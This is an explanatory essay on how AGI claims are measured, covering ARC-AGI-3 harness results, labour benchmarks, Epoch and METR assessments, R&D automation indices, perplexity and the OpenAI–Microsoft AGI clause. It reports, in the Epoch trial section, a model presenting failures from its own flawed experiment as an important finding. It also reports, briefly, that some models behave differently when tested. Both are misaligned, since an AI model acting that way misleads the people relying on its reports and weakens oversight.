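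By the time Astra came out in September, the foundation was publishing results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model keep its hidden reasoning between moves and use its developer's compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

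| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact in the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost perfectly even with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in this setup than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper. So the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% mostly reflects how much the model could remember from one move to the next.

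The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the people who took the test remembered their own reasoning. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it tests them all under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which is a reasonable goal but a stricter condition than people faced when they took the test.

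Comparing scores from different harnesses is harder to defend. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, though Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI's choice of settings also affected the headline figure. Live Science reported that an early draft of the announcement gave 98.6%. The published version gave 99.9%. These match the table's figures for maximum and high effort, respectively. If that explains the change, OpenAI replaced one real result with another, the best of six.

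### Why a near-perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its games cover a small range of skills, and each is a predictable puzzle with a fixed way to win. A person starting a new job has to cope with vague instructions, colleagues who change their minds, and goals that may turn out to be wrong. ARC Prize therefore treats the result as major progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

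The test also measures efficiency only by the number of actions taken. ARC Prize treats this as a measure of learning from experience, and Astra did better on it than people did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, the score doesn't count computation inside the model, so a model can work through a thousand possibilities before each move without losing a point. Astra was also much more expensive than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if that covers the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus a bonus for each one they finished.

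It can also be unclear whether a model learned to learn or just practised many similar puzzles. The foundation believes such practice happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its two earlier benchmarks, though perhaps by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched the numbers to the colours that ARC-AGI uses, so it had almost certainly seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material in training. A developer could also have a model generate millions of puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions. The private test questions would then no longer be very new to the model, even though they had stayed secret.

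The public evidence about Opus 5 is mixed in the same way. ARC Prize credited its jump on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared this with its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on that genre of puzzle, but his test could not show what data Anthropic had used.

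Anthropic can check what is in its models' training data. A developer that wanted to know whether it had built AGI could also write new tests that are very different from anything in its training data. Outsiders have to guess whether a test is different enough, because they can't see that data.

### When a test stops being useful

A benchmark also becomes less informative as scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems meant to test expert-level mathematics, and describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores can barely rise further. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability.

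These results are impressive, but a model far better than Astra could gain only two points on the first test and none on the second. If OpenAI had such a model in-house and published its scores on these tests, outsiders could not tell how much better it was. A high score sets a rough minimum for what a model can do on problems of that kind, but doesn't show how much more it can do.

Tests are reaching this stage faster. The ARC Prize Foundation considers ARC-AGI-1 to have been a durable test from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months before Astra reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A law or contract that defined AGI by a score on a named benchmark could be out of date within a year, and people would then have to decide whether to accept the result or change the test.

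One response is to combine many benchmarks into an index, but indexes can disagree. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave Astra the highest score on its index, 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, has its own index. On the edition that Live Science cited, Astra and Sol tied at 61, behind Fable 5.1. A company could cite Epoch's index as evidence of a great leap, or Artificial Analysis's to play the leap down.

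### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to what people mean by work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, developed it with Scale Labs. It has 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, including architectural drawings, animation, audio editing, data analysis and web apps. Each project comes with the original brief, the input files and the finished work of a paid professional. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a person needed an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5. Half of the projects cost $200 or less.

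Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index launched, the best system scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. All three models are older than Astra, so the best current models may well do better.

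The increase is large for under eight months, though part of it may come from better software around the models. Even Fable 5 failed on about five projects in six, and some failures are easy to miss. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an architecture project for which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was meant to show was still flawed, which someone could notice only by opening the 3D file.

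When the testers tried using AI judges instead of people, the AI judges put GPT-5.5's automation rate at almost three times the rate human judges gave, and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times. The AI judges ranked the models in the right order, but a developer that relied on them to decide whether its new model could do most jobs could sincerely reach the wrong answer.

The index can also understate a model's abilities. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out projects that need physical labour, direct contact with a client or long evaluation. Many of the remaining projects require specialised design software, which AI agents still use badly. A model could therefore do very well at writing, analysis and programming and still get a low automation rate. The index is good evidence about whether a system can take over complete digital projects, but weaker evidence about other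 cognitive work.

Outside testing of this kind also depends on access. Evaluators had assessed Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Its rate on those projects was 16.1%, and its overall rate would be 14.6% if it failed all the others. A model that never left the company would have no outside results unless the developer arranged the testing.

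### Work inside one organisation

Epoch ran a smaller experiment on its own staff's work. Its researchers collected tasks they do regularly, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and judged the models by the standard they use for employees. If a model met all the requirements for a task, Epoch could safely hand the task over to it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the top models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

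The 65% figure probably overstates how close the models are to automation. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models met the easier requirements first, and say that Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. In one case, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A person might have fixed the experiment in an hour, but anyone who trusted the report would have been misled about the models.

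The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model produced a chart with far too much in it, while a designer given the same task produced a simple one. Hong and colleagues had already dropped basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

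A later trial of newer models, reported in Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four others. None met the employee standard. Epoch is a single organisation with unusual work and its own preferences about charts, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But its researchers know the tasks intimately, so they can recognise a good answer better than most benchmark graders can, and they have no obvious reason to be easy on the models.

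### Which work should count

Several other benchmarks use office tasks and can cover more models, though their results are harder to interpret. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests whether an agent can complete a business process that runs across several applications. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists 41.4% for Astra and 31.4% for Fable 5.1. On 30 September, Google reported 51.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mynavi News' *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026). That is an increase of about ten points within a month, though even Argon failed nearly half the test. The figure is also Google's own, and at first the company gave access to the model only to trusted specialists in cyber defence.

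Journal du Net also found that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely ran their tests under identical conditions. On the results it considered comparable, Astra led in business automation and scientific work, Fable 5.1 led on a broad exam of expert knowledge, and the two were almost level at operating a computer. Results like these would make it hard to argue that one model is "more general" than the other.

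OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so GDPval, the company's own benchmark of such work, should be especially relevant. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Artificial Analysis runs a version of the test, GDPval-AA v2, with tasks from 44 occupations. Live Science reported that Astra ranked well below Sol on it, although Astra was the newer model and had done far better on ARC-AGI-3. The ranking doesn't show how much worse Astra's work was, but it casts some doubt on the idea that models that improve at abstract puzzles also improve at real work.

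On Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional tasks, Astra used up to 65% less output than Opus 5. That affects the cost, but it is weak evidence of whether the work was good enough to use.

Benchmark designers also have to choose which jobs to include. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by each industry's share of the economy or by the US government's list of occupations. They expect most of the income from AI to come from a few fields where advanced ability is worth a high price. Their benchmark covers 11 of these, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. When the benchmark launched on 2 November, the best model scored 12%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was in the lead by the end of the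 month, but thought it was bad at software engineering.

Testing models on demanding tasks in chip design and trading makes sense for an investor who wants to see which frontier model is improving, but it is less suitable as a test for AGI. A system could fail 88% of those tasks and still do most ordinary office work. Most office workers could not design a chip either. If AGI is defined as the ability to do most work, a test for it would need to include ordinary jobs in roughly the proportions in which people do them.

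### Why businesses adopt AI more slowly than scores rise

Hong and colleagues begin by asking why AI outperforms people on one benchmark after another while its effect on the economy seems to grow more slowly. Part of the explanation is that benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade and that distinguish new models from old ones, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. A higher score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be more useful to an employer.

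Another part is the time spent checking. Suppose a report takes an employee four hours to write. An AI can draft it at once, but the employee needs an hour to check the draft and must write the report from scratch if the draft is unusable. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is 1 + 4(1 − *p*) hours.

- At a success rate of 15.8%, the best figure on the Remote Labor Index, the employee spends about 4.4 hours and would have been better off without the AI.
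- At 25%, using the AI makes no difference.
- At 50%, the expected time falls to three hours.
- At 90%, it falls to 1.4 hours, most of which is checking.

In this example, a model could improve from 2.5% to 15.8% without changing how the office works. The savings begin only after that, and the largest comes when the employer trusts the model enough to stop checking its work. Real offices are more flexible, because people can often repair a flawed draft. But the example shows why AI use for a given task might stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, as happened with basic charts at Epoch.

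An employer would also need to know how often a model makes things up. OpenAI's internal tests put this at 4.2% for Astra, down from 12.2% for Sol. Artificial Analysis measured 51%, down from 92%. The two tests evidently measure different things. Both show an improvement, but an employer can't use either to predict the rate on its own documents. OpenAI changed its published figure to 2.0% after the launch and soon changed it back, according to Live Science.

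Price is another obstacle. OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for Sol. Live Science reported that a typical task in Artificial Analysis's general tests cost about 75% more with Astra, even though it used slightly fewer tokens. Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of the most advanced models. A company may therefore choose a cheaper model that is good enough, so the best model will be used for only a small and unusual selection of work.

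So slow adoption is poor evidence that AGI does not exist. The trials are much better evidence, because the testers tried to use the models and the models' work fell short.

### Where the results conflict

The same model can master an unfamiliar game in half the usual number of moves and then misread its own failed experiment. The ARC Prize Foundation offers a possible explanation in its paper, arguing that today's reasoning models automate work well in fields where they have enough background knowledge and where training can provide an exact check on whether an answer is right. A mathematical proof can be checked step by step and a program can be run against tests, but there is no such check for whether a chart is too crowded or a research question is worth asking.

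The explanation fits most of these results. Astra's best scores are in mathematics, hacking and puzzle games, where success is easy to verify. At Epoch, the models did worst where the task needed judgement. The explanation fits AutomationBench less well, because a computer can usually check whether an agent updated the right record, and the best model still failed about half the time. The length of the tasks may be part of the reason. If a process has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it will finish without an error only about 54% of the time.

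The published trials are evidence against the models they covered being AGI under definitions that require broad competence at work. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can reply that the trials require professional quality, and that many people would also fail to produce a usable animation or architectural drawing. That reply is fair if AGI means matching an average adult, but it carries little weight under the work-based definition in OpenAI's Charter.

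The gap may not last. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that an AI able to solve the games would still need many more actions than a person, and that this difference would persist. Within six months, Astra could solve them without needing many more actions than a person.

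## What developers measure inside their own companies

Outsiders can test only the models that a developer lets them use, while the developer can also watch a model during training and see what its own staff can do with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. Such evidence can reveal a large advance months before the public sees the model responsible. It is less suited to recognising AGI, because most of it concerns one kind of work, AI research.

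### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company published several measurements alongside the claim:

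- By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile the figure was more than $7,000.
- Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time had been lower than the human total.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.
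- Researchers asked each other for less technical help, and one team that used to hold office hours for this stopped holding them.
- Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths.

As eWeek explains, the figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. An agent that fails and starts again adds to the total.

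Success rates are more informative, but over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, but it also includes tasks of a few days, while this figure covers tasks of at most one working day. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The definition sets no minimum success rate or limit on help, so it was up to OpenAI to decide when its system had become an intern.

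People at OpenAI still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue, and agents did very little high-level planning. If the company had a model that could do the work of a skilled adult in most jobs, its own staff would probably be the first to find that the model needed far less help. The summer's figures are therefore evidence against AGI in that demanding sense. They are much weaker evidence about whether the agents matched an average adult, because an average adult could not do a day's AI research either.

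### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published a broader measurement on 17 September. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from automation level 0 (AL0), where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

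By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks. AI judges were much too generous on the Remote Labor Index, and Anthropic's index could have a similar bias. However, a constant bias would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%.

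Records of this kind can also miss work that people do in their heads. If a researcher spends a week deciding that an experiment isn't worth running, the decision may leave a single line in Slack, while an agent that runs the experiment leaves pages of text. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. If a developer is replacing researchers with AI, that share should rise as it spends more on computers and less on salaries, regardless of what its staff or models write about it.

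### Why automating the work need not double its pace

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated research. One way to meet it is for AI to help the company make as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

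In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that this had not happened. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company estimated an acceleration of less than a factor of two and was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. But it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

That finding is compatible with the automation index, because the index measures who does the work, while the acceleration estimate measures how fast the resulting models improve.

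- For 10 of those hours AI is no help, so they still take 10 hours.
- For 64 hours AI collaborates and people work one and a half times as fast. That part now takes about 43 hours.
- For 26 hours AI leads, and supervising it takes a fifth of the original time, or about 5 hours.

The project now takes about 58 hours, so the team works 1.7 times as fast even though AI contributes to 90% of the work. If collaboration made people twice as fast instead, the total would fall to about 47 hours and the pace would more than double, but the index would be the same.

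The remaining parts of a process also limit the gains from speeding up one part, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was producing more code. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applies a similar argument to code output. If half of researchers' time goes to other work that they cannot speed up, even instant programming could at most double the amount of useful code. His colleagues disagree with some of his assumptions, and in practice people can shift some effort away from a bottleneck. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, and expects computing power to be a limit too.

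The August risk report covered models that existed by 15 July. People probably directed much of the work behind those models more closely than the August figure of 26% suggests, because Claude led almost none of the research in February.

### When the estimate reached two

The August finding held only until 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of work. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its data. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

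Their main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR, allowing for more than statistical error, judged that the true figure could lie between 1.3 and 3.

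METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly AI that assisted researchers rather than working alone. The index uses tests with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's concern that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

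This result depended on unreleased models. METR's data included three, which had finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos line, and had otherwise continued at the same rate. When METR counted newer internal models, its estimate rose to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. So Anthropic could see an acceleration in its own data that outsiders could reasonably have missed.

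Outsiders still can't check most of the case that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because the company redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, is quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

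METR also re-examined the August finding. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR's researchers calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) went further and argued that the threshold had been crossed by November. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the redacted evidence.

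Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a filing for its share sale. Its policy allows this when it observes or expects a doubling, and it relied on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are consistent because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about one model. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted its forecasts from METR's report.

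In the filings, Anthropic also warned investors on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened. The company was late to notice the change even though it had better data about its own progress than anyone else. Part of the delay comes from the measurements, because a benchmark trend becomes visible only when there are new models to test, and by then the research that produced them is over.

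### What perplexity measures

OpenAI disclosed a different kind of internal measurement on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published perplexity figures for the company's models as they stood at the end of pretraining. Perplexity is one of the earliest available signs of progress, because a developer can calculate it without asking the model to do a task. The formula is:

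perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*)

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a text that the model did not see in training and split it into *N* tokens. For each token, record *p*, the probability the model gave it before seeing it.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and add the results together (Σ means "sum").
3. Divide by *N* and reverse the sign. This gives the average log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss.
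4. Apply the exponential function, exp, which undoes the logarithm.

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, each logarithm is about −0.69, so the log-perplexity is about 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely options. If the model gives half of the tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8, the perplexity rises to 4. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

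OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code. Pachocki gave log-perplexities, and the table converts them on the usual assumption that he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki linked to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
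| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

The differences look small, but they are averaged over many tokens, most of which are probably easy to predict. To predict the few hard ones, a model may need to understand what a program does. Pachocki described mathematicians at OpenAI watching a single Slack thread fill with answers to questions they had long thought about. Staff could see that something had changed before anyone outside the company had used the model.

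### Why the figures are hard to compare

Developers can compare perplexity scores only if they use the same text, because code, for example, is often more predictable than a novel. Even then, a model trained mostly on code will do better on code than an equally capable model trained on something else. Pachocki acknowledged that performance on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data OpenAI had trained them on.

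The models must also split the text into comparable tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of (1/2)^100. If one model's tokeniser, the program that splits the text, divides the passage into 100 tokens, the average probability per token is 1/2 and the perplexity is 2. If the other's divides it into 50 longer tokens, the average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, even though both models predicted the passage equally well. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can reduce a model's perplexity simply by changing the size of its vocabulary.

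Microsoft could make a fair comparison because it used OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a suggestion from Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that companies with other tokenisers divide by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. Both models in the example above would then get the same score. The post also mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change of tokeniser after GPT-4, which would distort the early part of its trend.

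A more serious problem for recognising AGI is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores on OpenAI's chart. Yet GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Most of the improvement in those years came from later training and from teaching models to reason before answering.

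A low score also doesn't show which abilities come with it. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value, and that OpenAI may not yet be testing for the next ones. A sharp fall in perplexity is therefore a good reason to examine a model more closely, but no value would let a developer conclude that it had AGI. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, which the company attributed mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

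### How a developer can misjudge its own model

A company can miss an ability in its own model if it elicits that ability poorly. OpenAI found that GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively, but only later developed the training methods that drew this ability out more fully and led to its reasoning models. Even an honest, careful assessment of GPT-4 at its release could have understated what the underlying model made possible.

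Software settings can have a similar effect. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 because it had expected a higher one, and traced the low score to the harness. A developer with no such expectation is less likely to investigate.

Staff can also overestimate how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Some employees may also have counted time saved on programs that they would not previously have bothered to write.

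METR (2026) had already found problems with a staff survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It judged that the survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and Anthropic's framing of the questions. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Employees also have a stake in the answer, since they may want their work to look important, particularly when their company is about to sell shares, or may prefer to avoid a finding that would slow a release. These motives could bias their answers in different directions, so it's hard to correct for them by raising or lowering the estimate.

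Some models can also tell when people are testing them and behave differently, so even a well-designed internal test may not show what they would do in ordinary use.

Measurements from several sources reduce these risks. If the automation index and the capability trend rose sharply while the need for human help fell sharply, a developer would have much better grounds for a conclusion than any poll could give it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company's published figures agree with its unpublished ones.

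### Thresholds for danger

Developers' safety frameworks, their written policies for handling dangerous abilities, contain tests with consequences. But their capability thresholds are based on specific dangers, not on whether a system is AGI. The "critical" threshold that Astra reached at OpenAI is about hacking. A model can be extremely dangerous at hacking and still fall short of an ordinary employee at other work, as Astra did in Epoch's trial. A system could also match skilled adults at most desk jobs without being able to break into a well-protected network.

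Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to AGI. The company can meet it either through the doubling of progress or with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. There would be a strong case for calling such a model AGI under a definition based on work, though it might still lack abilities that other jobs require. Anthropic wrote in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to do this. The company declared the threshold met on 10 November because of the pace of progress, so the announcement was not a claim to have reached AGI.

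Anthropic's policy commits it to more than a claim of AGI would. The company plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to look for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. When OpenAI published its own research measurements in September, the programmer Simon Willison noted how often the term "recursive self-improvement" now appeared and remarked that it seemed to be the company's "new AGI" (Willison, 2026). Self-improvement is easier to measure than AGI, since a developer can count interventions and compare one year's progress with another's. But a developer can track these things without ever testing whether its model could do the work of a nurse, a teacher or an accountant.

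## The contract that once made AGI a legal event

For almost seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had an "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI was found to have reached AGI. The companies changed the terms several times before apparently dropping the clause in April 2026. OpenAI never declared AGI under it, so we can't tell from this episode whether a company would make a false declaration for money. But the two companies did struggle to agree on a test when billions of dollars depended on the result.

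### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Brockman stressed that OpenAI had no obligation to license any particular technology, and told Fortune (2019) that it would refuse if a licence went against its mission. The AGI exception was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

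In the announcement, Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person could. He compared it to a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it used the definition from OpenAI's Charter, about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. That standard seems lower than Brockman's, since a system could meet it without composing nearly as well as Bach.

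The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had the power to decide whether OpenAI had attained AGI. If it decided that OpenAI had, the AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licences. The board had six members when VentureBeat wrote about the arrangement. It still had this power in September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI and also had the power to decide whether AGI had been reached, and the Charter's wording left it plenty of room for judgment. But the board would have had to be careful, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to sue over a doubtful declaration.

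### The $100 billion test

When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a test based on profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by the technology news site The Information. The report said OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

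This definition makes more sense given how OpenAI paid its investors. It had capped their profits, at 100 times the original investment for the first backers. A system able to earn the full amount would in theory let OpenAI pay them everything it had promised. Willison recalls a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, hands its investors a cheque for their capped return and says goodbye. The investors complain but have no legal recourse because they agreed to the terms.

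Microsoft's share of the total was $92 billion at the time, according to The Decoder. The same figure later appeared in court. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set it as the target return on investments of about $13 billion, roughly seven times that amount. This supports the reported origin of the number, though a target return is not a definition of AGI.

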